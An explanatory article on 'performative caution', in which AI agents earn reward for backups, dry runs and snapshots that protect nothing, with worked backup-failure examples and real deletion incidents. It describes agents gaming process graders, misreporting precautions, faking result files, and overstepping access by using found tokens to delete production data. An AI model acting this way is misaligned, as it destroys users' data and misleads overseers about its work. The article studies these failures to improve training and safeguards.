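# Performative caution: how AI agents can earn rewards for backups and dry runs that protect nothing

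## What is performative caution?

Performative caution means taking precautions that earn credit for looking careful but do not reduce the chance or size of a loss. The term applies here to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line, a database or a cloud service. Such an agent can delete a company's records, so developers want it to back up data before changing it and to preview a deletion before making it. But when training rewards the visible step, an agent can earn the reward for a backup that would not restore any data.

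In an invented example, a small online shop tells two agents to delete every account in its customer database that has been idle for five years. The first agent exports the database with a standard dump command and sends the file to storage at a different provider. It then loads the file into an empty test database, checks that the contents match the live tables, and only then deletes the idle accounts. The second agent runs the same dump command with a wrong password. The command line creates the output file before the dump program starts, so the failed login leaves an empty file with a sensible name on the same disk as the database. This agent also deletes the accounts, and reports that it backed up the data first.

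In both transcripts (the full records of what each agent did and wrote), a dump command comes before a delete command, so a grader that checks for this order gives both agents full marks. If the shop later discovers that the deletion removed a thousand active customers' records, it can restore them from the tested copy but not from the empty file. If the deletion was correct, nobody ever opens either file or discovers the difference between the agents.

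### Agents and reversible steps

A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, finds the commands in that text, runs them and returns their output to the model. The harness can also impose limits, such as requiring a person's approval for a deletion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. Precautions also depend on both, because the model can issue a command to make a backup, or the harness can make one whatever the model outputs.

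A backup is a copy of data kept to restore the original after a loss. A snapshot records the state of a disk, database or folder at one moment, often on the same system as the original. A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. Staging holds a change back from the live system, either in a staging environment, which is a test copy of the service, or in a queue where a person reviews changes before they take effect. Soft deletion marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set period, during which the deletion can be undone.

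An incident on April 24, 2026, showed how much such arrangements matter. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts how a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, with a single call to its cloud host, Railway. Railway already had soft deletion, but only through its dashboard. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, that a person who deleted a storage volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway later recovered the data and applied the 48-hour window to both routes.

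Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agent actions by how fully they can be undone. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing and need no undoing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse but allow a repair, as when a correction follows a mistaken email. Irreversible actions allow neither, and one of the paper's examples is deleting unique data without a backup. A good copy moves that deletion into a milder class, but an agent that performs caution by saving an empty file as its backup leaves the deletion irreversible. Zhai and colleagues also prove that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user turns out to want, no later plan, however well reasoned, can satisfy the user in full. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows clearly why reversible steps matter.

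Developers have written this preference into their guidance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to favour approaches that are easy to reverse. Its list of ways to limit damage includes "Backing up state before irreversible steps" and "Conducting successful dry-runs prior to executing actions". In one example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the model proposes archiving them so that the user can get them back. This text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a revision in August 2026 but mention no change to the passage. The company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also describes training the model to avoid destructive actions.

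### How training scores an agent

Such training relies on reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely. If two attempts get the same score, the procedure favours neither. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the policy, the learned rule by which an agent chooses its actions, optimizes the reward its designer implemented, even if the designer intended something else. When an agent exploits a gap between the implemented reward and the designer's intent instead of doing the task, researchers call it reward hacking.

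An outcome reward scores the final result. In the shop's case, it would check that the idle accounts are gone and the active ones remain. A process reward scores steps along the way, such as whether a backup came before the deletion. The outcome is also distinct from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

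The grader is whatever assigns the score. It can be a program that searches a log or inspects a file, a language model that applies a written rubric, or a reward model, which is a separate network that developers train to predict good scores. Anthropic's guide also includes human graders, which it describes as expensive and slow. The guide is more about testing than training, but the same checks can serve equally well as training rewards.

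### Why developers reward the step

An agent rewarded only for outcomes learns little about backups, because a backup affects the outcome only when something goes wrong, which seldom happens. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, or single actions by agents, on the company's public interface and classed 0.8 percent, about 8,000, as irreversible. Claude, the company's own model, classified the calls, and nobody checked the underlying data by hand. The irreversible calls include actions such as emailing a customer, so calls that destroyed data somebody wanted are presumably even rarer. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 models go beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the absolute rates remain low.

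Suppose that one deletion in a thousand goes wrong. In the other 999 attempts, the tested copy and the empty file lead to the same final state, so an outcome reward scores them equally. A developer could test the backup by destroying the data after the agent has finished, attempting a restore and comparing the result with the original. But this requires a disposable copy of the system and time for a restore on every attempt, whereas finding a backup command in a log takes a line or two of code.

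Anyone measuring whether a model follows guidance like OpenAI's faces the same choice. OpenAI has published a suite of tests, Model Spec Evals, that measures how well models follow its document, and any such suite must turn an instruction like "back up state" into something a grader can check. The natural thing to check is whether the step took place. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* suggests checking whether an agent that modifies a build file runs the local validator before declaring the work complete. One of Anthropic's sample graders, for a customer refund, requires calls that verify the customer's identity, process the refund and send a confirmation, and also checks that the refund went through. These checks are sensible, but the final state usually doesn't show whether a backup worked, as it does for a refund.

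In its guide, Anthropic warns against the "common instinct" to check that agents followed particular steps. Such checks are too strict, it says, since agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. When the step is a precaution, the check can also be too lenient, because it passes a command that has the right name but no effect. Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. For backups, this helps only if the grader counts the backup file as part of what the agent produced and opens it.

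### The forms it takes

The empty file in the shop's database is a sham backup because it satisfies the grader but could not restore the data after the loss in question. A sham backup may also be complete but untested, so nobody knows whether it works, or it may share a disk with the original, so one event destroys both. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one call wiped both. Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an October 2026 incident at a Swedish television production, where a backup system had failed and the crew had to recut a whole season from raw footage. The broadcaster blamed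 "the human factor", not AI. In both cases the weak backup was part of the systems around the agent, so the incidents illustrate the loss but are not evidence of how rewards affect agents.

A dry run fails differently, because its preview may be accurate. An agent might need to make one folder match another and run the synchronising command in preview mode. The output lists 3,000 files that the command would delete, including this year's invoices. The agent then runs the command for real, and the list has no effect on its decision. OpenAI's wording specifies "successful" dry runs, and the requirement depends entirely on that adjective. A grader that checks only for the preview option cannot detect whether the agent acted on the preview.

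A snapshot can be genuine and restore perfectly, yet protect nothing because the action that follows it is harmless. An agent that takes a snapshot before reading a table, or before writing a scratch file it could delete, still collects whatever credit the grader gives for snapshots. Anthropic met a similar problem with web search, where a test that checks only whether a model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything. This is an analogy from a different tool, but the incentive has the same structure.

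The remaining form of performative caution arises from the grader. The agent may have taken no precaution, or a useless one, but it writes in its closing message that it proceeded carefully and secured the data beforehand. A language model grading against a rubric line such as "the agent took appropriate precautions" may accept the message as proof. A grader that scores behaviour above its true worth in this way is an optimistic grader, and it can give a careful-sounding message the reward meant for making a restorable copy.

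### Error, lack of skill and deception

The agent with the empty file may have missed an error message, or it may not know that a failed dump leaves a file behind. It may also have seen the zero bytes and claimed a backup anyway to mislead the shop. The commands in the log and the agent's closing message can be the same in all three cases.

Honest error is common enough to suspect first. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when the model had full access to the machine without protective isolation, tried to create a temporary home directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, and deleted the real one by mistake. No precaution earned credit in those cases. An agent can also be too pessimistic. After a Replit coding agent deleted a database in July 2025, it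 wrongly told the owner that the data could not be restored. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* cites a company spokesman who attributed the statement to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements. An agent that was only trying to look careful would be unlikely to have made that claim.

Performative caution describes what a backup earned and what it protected, whereas error, lack of skill and deception explain how an empty backup came about. The term implies no intent to deceive. An empty file may be an accident when it first appears in training, but if the grader rewards it, training makes the same conduct more likely, and the accident can become a habit. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, separates ordinary false positives, in which an incomplete test passes bad work, from reward hacking, in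 which the agent reaches a passing result by an illegitimate route. A grader that once passes an empty backup left by a failed login has produced a false positive, but an agent that has learned to satisfy the grader's search for a dump command, and does no more than that, is hacking the reward.

*Tmax* (2026) describes a small model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning to work on a command line. Asked to process a set of financial documents, the agent accidentally deleted the originals. It then created placeholder files under the same names and wrote the results table by hand, reasoning that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state". The placeholders covered up a loss that had already happened, so this is a case of faked results rather than faked precautions. The faked results did not pass the grader, which scored the attempt zero.

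## When does a backup fail to protect the data?

A backup protects data if someone can use it after a loss to restore the earlier state completely and in time. The copy must exist, and it must be complete, uncorrupted and recent enough to be useful. It must survive the event that destroys the original, and the password or access token that lets someone delete the original must not also let them delete the copy. Someone must also know how to restore it. A backup that fails one of these conditions can be worthless even if it meets all the others.

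Most of the evidence on how backups fail comes from accounts that companies and their customers published after losing data. These incidents show how a nominal backup fails when somebody needs it, but none shows an agent gaming a reward. In one of the best documented, at GitLab in 2017, people made all the mistakes.

### What the file contains

Suppose the invented online shop runs PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, and its database has the name `shop`. PostgreSQL's standard dump program is `pg_dump`, and a script might compress the dump as it goes:

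```
pg_dump shop | gzip > shop.sql.gz
```

If `pg_dump` cannot log in to the database, it prints an error and sends no data to `gzip`, which still creates a valid file of about 20 bytes. By default, the shell (the program that runs the commands) reports only the exit code of the last command in a chain like this one. That command is `gzip`, which returns 0 because it detected no error. The backup therefore appears to have succeeded, even though the file contains no data.

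On January 31, 2017, GitLab, which hosts software projects, found that its daily database dumps had been failing. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that an engineer meant to clear the data directory of a secondary database server but ran the command on the primary one, deleting about 300 GB before stopping it. The cloud storage that should have held the dumps was empty. The dump job ran on a server with no database of its own, where GitLab's software defaulted to version 9.2 of `pg_dump`. The database was version 9.6, so the program stopped with an error each time. The error triggered a warning email, but the receiving mail server rejected it because it lacked the required authentication. During the outage, GitLab also noted a colleague's report that the backups were producing files "only a few bytes in size", which would have passed any check that a file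 existed.

A file can also be valid and incomplete:

```
pg_dump --schema-only shop > shop.sql
```

This command copies the table definitions but none of the rows. It exits with 0 and writes a non-empty file, but restoring that file would give the shop an empty customer table.

A backup's large size is weak evidence that it protects the data. *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a June 2026 post by the customer mycal2 on Railway's support forum, describes an attempt to restore a production database from two backups of about 1.1 GB each. Staff said that both backups were intact and blamed a real bug in the restore process. Five days later, they reported that the rows had disappeared from the database before the oldest backup was made, so every backup was an accurate copy of an empty database. Railway rebuilt the records of nine dental practices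 from deleted data still on the disk, but could not recover some large fields, such as photo galleries.

Whether a copy is complete also depends on what its owner needs to recover. The Swedish television crew that lost its edit still had the raw footage. But Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that recutting the season will take hundreds of people and months of work, and has delayed the premiere from November 22 to 2027.

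Corruption can happen without any error message. Here the shop copies its database files directly:

```
cp -r /var/lib/postgresql/data /mnt/backup/
```

A running database keeps changing its files while they are being copied, so the last files in the copy belong to a later state than the first. The `cp` command normally exits with 0 because it did copy the files, but the database may not start from the copy, or may start with damaged tables. A file's date doesn't show whether its contents are intact either. In *CRITICAL DATA LOSS*, an unconfirmed report from August 2026, a Railway customer described a file of guests' replies that kept its name and old timestamp after a storage outage but had lost all its contents.

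A complete and valid copy may still be too old:

```
rsync --ignore-existing shop.dump /mnt/offsite/
```

The option makes the copying program skip any file whose name is already in use at the destination. If January's `shop.dump` is there, the program leaves it in place and exits with 0, so the shop's backup still contains January's data.

How recent a backup must be depends on how much work the owner is willing to lose. GitLab was lucky that an engineer had taken a snapshot for load testing about six hours before the deletion, because the regular snapshot was almost 24 hours old. The company still lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Replit announced daily backups for its customers' production databases in *September 4, 2026* (2026), a list of product changes. Customers have to turn them on, and could still lose nearly a day's changes.

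Point-in-time recovery narrows that gap by keeping a continuous record of changes, from which the owner can rebuild the database as it stood at a chosen moment. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, Railway's guide for customers, warns that this works only from the first full backup after the customer enables it. An agent that turns it on just before a risky change must therefore wait for that backup to finish.

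All these commands can exit with 0 because an exit code shows only whether the command detected an error. Most conditions for a useful backup depend on facts outside the command. The shop's needs determine which tables matter, and the time of the loss determines whether the copy is recent enough. The storage layout and the account's permissions determine what else can destroy the copy. A nonzero exit code is still good evidence that a backup failed, so the code is worth checking. But a 0 rules out only some ways to fail, and a file's presence rules out fewer still, since the shell can create the file before the dump starts.

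### What else the same event destroys

Now suppose that the shop makes a perfect dump and saves it here:

```
pg_dump --format=custom --file=/data/backups/shop.dump shop
```

If `/data` is also the disk that holds the database, a disk failure destroys both. The disk is then a failure domain, a set of things that one event destroys together. The chance of losing everything is

P(total loss) = P(original lost) × P(copy unusable, given that the original is lost).

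The chance of losing both the original and the backup depends heavily on whether the same event can destroy both. In an invented example, the original has a 2% chance of being lost. If an independent backup is unusable 5% of the time, the chance of total loss is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. If the event that destroys the original also destroys a same-disk copy 90% of the time, the chance is 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%. Counting the 5% of surviving copies that are unusable for other reasons raises this only to 1.81%.

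The independent backup removes 95% of the risk, while the same-disk copy removes about 10%. Someone who tested the same-disk copy on ordinary days might find it usable 95% of the time and conclude that the shop's risk was 0.1%. That estimate would be 18 times too low, because the disk was working on every day they tested. Making more copies on the same disk would barely reduce the risk.

But disk failure is only one threat. An agent might mean to clear one customer's email address and run this instead:

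```
psql shop -c "UPDATE customers SET email = NULL"
```

The command lacks a condition that limits it to one customer, so it erases every address. The disk is unharmed, and the shop can restore the addresses from the dump beside the database. If such a mistake also has a probability of 2%, and either kind of copy is unusable 5% of the time, the two copies are equally good against it:

| | Chance of total loss from disk failure | Chance of total loss from a bad edit |
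|---|---|---|
| No backup | 2% | 2% |
| Copy on the same disk | about 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Independent copy | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Whether a backup protects the data depends on the threat. A live replica, a second database that continuously repeats every change to the first, has the opposite weakness to a copy on the same disk. It survives the failure of the first database's disk but normally repeats a bad edit within moments. GitLab kept a replica as a standby server, not for recovering lost data. The replica was no help when GitLab lost data in 2017, because engineers had already wiped it to repair the replication.

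In April 2026, PocketOS lost its database and its backups together because both were on a single volume, which put them in the same failure domain. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the most recent other copy he could restore was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and began to reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, customers were arriving to pick up vehicles from car rental firms that had no record of who they were.

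Crane posted on April 27, three days after the deletion, that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reproduces the post. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had spread to the backups' records, which made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. The data had survived, but PocketOS could not use it for those three days.

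The recovery led another customer to expect more protection than Railway provided. In May 2026, docrocket-mad asked Railway for the same recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command inside the database had deleted all its tables. According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume. Here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command, so without their own backups the customer had nothing to roll back to.

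In *Changelog #0288* (2026), Railway extended its 48-hour undo window to its programming interface, but the protection depends on the exact command. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create asked for help that same month after replacing a volume, and was told that the window covers a deleted volume but not a wiped one. Railway's current documentation, *Backups*, still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

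A failure domain can be as large as an account with a cloud provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a fund that managed $124 billion. Google's replication across regions did not stop the deletion, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company. For a small business, a second provider adds cost and work. In *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, posted after the PocketOS incident, document8n called using one provider to back up another excessive and considered keeping the backups in a storage bucket within the same Railway project. A Railway employee replied that such a bucket is convenient but "not a real backup" if something takes down the whole project.

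### Who can delete the copy

Distance does not protect a copy from someone who has permission to delete it. Suppose that `offsite` is the shop's storage at a different provider, and that an agent can run both of these commands:

```
rclone copy shop.dump offsite:shop-backups
rclone purge offsite:shop-backups
```

Suppose a shop's AI agent can run two commands, one that uploads a dump of the shop's data to a remote location and one that deletes every backup in that location. If both commands use the same stored credentials, the backup is safe from a disk failure in the shop's office but not from the agent. An agent that deletes the wrong thing because it has misunderstood which system it is working on can easily make the same mistake with the backups.

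PocketOS's agent had far more access than its task required. It was working in the staging environment when its credentials failed, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete production volumes. He complains that Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations. Abdelwahab says Railway did have tokens limited to one workspace or project, but the setup page did not make clear which to choose, and the easiest path produced a token with access to the whole account. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive replied that this should not have been possible and that the company had evals, or tests of agent behaviour, for it.

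At DataTalks.Club, a site for data courses, one command deleted both the database and its automated snapshots. The incident began on the evening of February 26, 2026, according to *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026). Alexey Grigorev managed the site with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a state file. He had moved to a new computer without the state file, so Terraform began to create everything again as if the site did not exist. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove the duplicates.

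He then copied over an archive from his old computer. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real site. It then ran a command that deletes everything on the list:

```
terraform destroy
```

The command deleted the site's infrastructure, including the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev found an event log entry for the previous night's backup, created at 2 a.m., but could not access the snapshot itself. The backup had existed, as the entry recorded, until the same command deleted it. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in the table of students' answers.

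Grigorev blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent and on backups he had not fully tested. Fortune (2026) also traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new computer. The agent had advised him to keep his new project's infrastructure separate from the course site's, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He has since made backups that Terraform does not manage and turned on deletion protection, which blocks deletion until someone switches it off. He notes that anyone with sufficient permissions can still do that from the command line, so he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. A developer who wants an agent to keep running commands can have the harness make the backups, using credentials that the agent never receives.

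### Whether anyone can restore it in time

A copy can meet every other condition and still be useless because nobody can open it. Suppose the shop encrypts its dump before sending it away:

```
gpg --symmetric shop.dump
```

A backup command can ask for a passphrase, write an encrypted copy and exit with 0. If the only record of the passphrase is on a server that is later lost, the copy is unreadable. Other restrictions are easier to overlook. Railway's volume backups, for example, can be restored only to the project and environment they came from, so a customer who has lost the project cannot restore them.

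Restoring a backup also takes time, and the owner may not know how much until the data is lost. GitLab's copy of its database was on cheap, slow disks in the staging environment, and moving it back took about 18 hours. The company had considered another type of snapshot for its database servers but never enabled it, partly because restoring one could take days and had once taken over a week. Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups. Railway's guide recommends a practice restore for this reason, with a record of how long it took and how old the dump was.

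In the Replit case of July 2025, the backup worked, but the agent said it wouldn't. Jason Lemkin had used the agent to build the deleted database for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

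SaaStr describes the agent's answer as deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. Ignorance is therefore enough to explain the false answer. The Stack found that Replit's public quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the answer himself. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement.

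The procedure has since changed. According to Replit, rolling back to a checkpoint now restores only the development database, and the production database needs point-in-time recovery or a scheduled backup. An agent that relied on the 2025 procedure to undo a production deletion would now wrongly expect a rollback to restore the data, which is a more dangerous mistake than wrongly believing the data can't be recovered.

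## When does a dry run or a snapshot add nothing?

A dry run adds nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the output showed. It leaves no copy to restore, so it can prevent a loss only by leading the agent to stop, change the command or investigate further. A snapshot can help even if the agent never looks at it again, but it adds nothing if the action could do no damage.

### What a dry run is worth

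Decision theorists call the benefit of learning something before acting the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when an agent should interrupt a user with a question. Their formula also fits a dry run:

V(q) = Σ_y P(y) × max_a E[U(a) | y] − max_a E[U(a)] − c

- q is the check, here a dry run, and V(q) is its value after costs.
- y is a possible output of the check, P(y) is the probability of that output, and Σ_y adds up the results for all outputs.
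- a is an action open to the agent, such as deleting a folder or leaving it alone.
- U(a) is how good the result of that action would be.
- E[U(a)] is the average of U(a) given what the agent knows now, and E[U(a) | y] is the average once it has seen output y.
- max_a means that the agent picks the action with the highest average.
- c is the cost of the check.

In an invented example, an agent is about to delete a folder. The deletion is worth 1 if the path is right and costs 10 if it is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0. Deleting at once is worth, on average,

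0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45.

A dry run costs 0.02 and reveals 90% of wrong paths, with no false alarms. If the agent heeds it, it deletes a wrong folder only in the 0.5% of cases that the dry run misses:

0.95 × 1 − 0.005 × 10 − 0.02 = 0.88.

The dry run nearly doubles the value of the task. But if the agent deletes the folder regardless of the output, the dry run lowers the value from 0.45 to 0.43.

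A dry run gives an agent more information but doesn't make it safer if the agent ignores the output. A clean preview cuts the chance of a wrong path from 5% to about 0.5%, and a warning raises it to 100%. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is still 5%, so an agent that deletes in both cases destroys the wrong folder as often as it would without the dry run. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) proves in general that a check doesn't change the expected loss from a fixed action and only uses extra resources.

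Many agents may fall between these extremes. If an agent heeds a fraction h of the warnings, the task is worth 0.43 + 0.45h. The dry run is worthwhile once h exceeds about 4.4%, because it lowers the task's value far less than the loss would. That makes h worth measuring, as researchers have begun to do with other checks. It is hard to estimate from logs of ordinary runs, because the preview is clean 95.5% of the time, and attentive and careless agents then run the same two commands. A tester can tell them apart much sooner by inserting a warning into the preview.

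Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, count a check as verification only if the agent must obey its result and a separate controller enforces this, so the check doesn't depend on the agent's attention. By that standard, a dry run is not verification if the agent may ignore its output.

Even a perfectly attentive agent should sometimes skip the dry run. With the other numbers fixed, the best decision depends on the cost of deleting the wrong folder:

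| Cost of deleting the wrong folder | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.44 | Delete without a dry run |
| About 0.44 to 186 | Run the preview and delete only if it is clean |
| Above 186 | Leave the folder alone, without a dry run |

A dry run takes more effort than it saves when a mistake would do little harm. If a mistake would be catastrophic, the risk is still too high to proceed after a clean dry run, because the dry run misses one wrong path in ten. A restorable backup can change that decision by reducing the harm a mistake would do.

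Wang and colleagues prove that a similar pattern holds for an agent deciding whether to recheck a remembered fact. A stored address might be good enough for posting routine documents but not for shipping something valuable. In one experiment, they kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the size of the possible loss. Their system checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases.

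The agent's next step may also be another check. A preview that lists 3,000 files for deletion might not settle whether anyone needs them, but it can lead the agent to compare the list with the files that the live website uses. Wang and colleagues found that scoring each check in isolation misses such pairs. With their chosen settings, looking two checks ahead raised the share of safe actions that their system allowed from 17% to 100%, and the system still allowed no harmful actions. Looking ahead also led to much more checking.

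*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies the same idea to questions that agents ask people. Its benchmark turns each decision into an optimization problem, so a solver can compute how much a missing fact could change the best choice. The controls are facts that don't change the plan.

### How a preview can mislead an attentive agent

A preview may check less than the real command does. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, offers two kinds of dry run:

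```
kubectl apply --dry-run=client -f shop.yaml
kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f shop.yaml
```

The client version prints the configuration the command would send but doesn't send it. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that this skips the server's own validation and the admission controllers, which check or alter each request before the server accepts it. The client version cannot reveal, for example, that the shop has used up its quota. The server version runs these checks but does not save the result. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the feature, the plain `--dry-run` flag at first still ran the weaker client version so that existing scripts would keep working. A grader that searches a log for "dry-run" would credit both versions.

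Even the server version does not show whether the software will run. Knative, which makes an extension to Kubernetes, notes that a server-side dry run starts no programs and contacts no outside systems. The shop could get a clean preview for a release that crashes as soon as it starts. The preview can also be wrong about the configuration. Red Hat's bug report *OCPBUGS 37165* describes a case where a user was switching between two ways of applying changes, and the server-side dry run still showed fields that the real command would remove.

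A dry run of the file-copying program `rsync` comes closer to an exact preview. According to its manual, *rsync(1)*, the itemized list of changes should be identical in a dry run and the real run that follows, barring "intentional trickery and system call failures". But a dry run sends no file data, so it would not show that the destination disk is too full for the copy.

An accurate preview can also go out of date. An agent might preview the deletion of a folder of old exports and then wait an hour for approval. If a colleague moves this month's invoices into the folder during that hour, the agent's command deletes them too. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) models this problem for decisions by language models, assuming relevant changes arrive at a constant average rate. If a relevant change arrives every ten hours on average, a preview has about a 90% chance of still being right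 after one hour and a 61% chance after five. The paper tests its theory only on synthetic decisions, but its advice to check again at the moment of action applies to deletions.

Terraform, the tool that deleted the DataTalks.Club database, offers a way to tie the preview to the action. An agent could run these two commands:

```
terraform plan
terraform apply
```

`terraform plan` prints the planned changes. `terraform apply`, run without a saved plan, then makes a new plan and by default asks for approval. In *terraform plan command*, HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, warns that other changes made in the meantime may alter the final effect, so users should check the final plan again. HashiCorp's *Command*, an older reference page for `apply`, describes the `-auto-approve` option, which skips the request for approval. An agent that uses it may carry out a plan that nobody has seen.

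A safer pair of commands saves the plan and then applies it:

```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

When Terraform applies a saved plan, it performs only the changes listed there, according to HashiCorp. The company's hosted service also discards a saved plan if the state changes before someone confirms the plan, according to HashiCorp's *modes and options*. But with the option `-refresh=false`, Terraform doesn't look for changes made outside Terraform, and HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or wrong.

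Checking a plan's exit code is no substitute for reading the plan. With the option `-detailed-exitcode`, Terraform returns 0 if the plan has no changes and 2 if it has any. The code is 2 whether the plan adds a label to a server or deletes the shop's database.

Sometimes the agent previews one command and runs another. A difference of one character can matter:

```
rsync -a --delete --dry-run -i photos/* /mnt/site/photos/
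rsync -a --delete photos/ /mnt/site/photos/
```

The `--delete` option removes files from the destination that are missing from the source. In the first command, the shell replaces the asterisk with the names of individual items, so `rsync` does not compare the two `photos` folders as a whole, and the preview lists no deletions at the top level of the destination. The second command does compare the folders and deletes every destination file that has no match in the source. An agent could read the preview carefully, find nothing wrong and still destroy the only copies of some photos.

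Users can also mistake a dry run for a real run. In *Question/comment about -n (dry run) flag of rsync* (Shandelman, 2020), a regular user complains of repeatedly puzzling over missing results before remembering that the command had run in dry-run mode. If an agent made this mistake while backing up files before a deletion, the output would list every file as if `rsync` had copied it, and the agent would delete the originals with no backup.

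### What needless snapshots cost

A snapshot taken before an agent reads a file may still help after a later mistake if the data has changed since the previous snapshot. But if the agent takes two snapshots and only reads files between them, the second adds almost nothing.

*RippleCP* (2026) measures this difference for coding agents by running the same task with and without a particular checkpoint (a snapshot of the agent's files and working context), continuing both runs to the same failure, and comparing the recoveries. A checkpoint's benefit depends on what the agent would otherwise fall back to. In the pilot study, checkpoints took an average of 4.38 seconds to create and averaged 13.94 MB in storage after compression.

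One snapshot takes little time and storage, but these add up over a long task. In the coding runs examined in *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), 77% of checkpoints followed steps that only read data. If the same proportion held for an agent that made a snapshot at each of 200 steps, 154 snapshots would be needless. At the pilot study's average time and size per snapshot, they would take about 11 minutes and 2.1 GB.

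Some systems save checkpoints in much less time. Dong, Du and colleagues measured about 1.07 seconds per checkpoint with E2B, an existing system for isolating agents, and 10.83 milliseconds with their own DeltaBox. DeltaBox saves only what has changed, and does so while the agent waits for the language model's next response. In tests where agents explored many possible solutions and often returned to earlier states, saving and restoring those states took 39–51% of the total time on the older systems and 1–2% on DeltaBox.

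The attention that snapshots take from human reviewers is harder to reduce. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each of the 154 needless snapshots would lose about 13 minutes, and might miss the one snapshot that mattered. Dong, Hu and colleagues subtract the user's time and effort from the value of each question. Across tasks such as booking flights and shopping online, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their experiments tested questions to users, so they support taking attention into account but do not measure how much of it snapshots take.

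### How extra snapshots can destroy a good one

Backup systems usually delete old snapshots to save space. The shop might use restic, a backup program, and run this command every night to keep only the ten newest:

```
restic forget --keep-last 10 --prune
```

At nine in the morning, the shop takes a good snapshot of its database. Five minutes later, an agent accidentally erases every customer's email address, and nobody notices. The agent then spends the day reading files and takes a snapshot of the database before each of 12 reads. That night, restic keeps the ten newest snapshots, none of which contains the addresses, and deletes the good one.

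The extra snapshots do harm here because they come after the damage. If the database had still been intact, any of them could have replaced the morning's copy. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that when agents restore earlier work, a snapshot can be technically consistent and still contain a document that failed validation, so choosing which version to restore is a separate problem from restoring it accurately. An agent that always restores the newest snapshot would recover the database without the addresses.

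Barring the agent from deleting backups does not solve this problem. restic's *Removing backup snapshots* describes an attacker who can add snapshots but not delete any. The attacker adds an empty snapshot for each of the last three weeks, dated slightly later than the real one. If the administrator's policy keeps the latest snapshot from each week, the next cleanup deletes the real ones. An agent with no bad intentions could cause the same kind of loss by taking too many snapshots.

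restic recommends a rule based on time for this situation:

```
restic forget --keep-within 7d --prune
```

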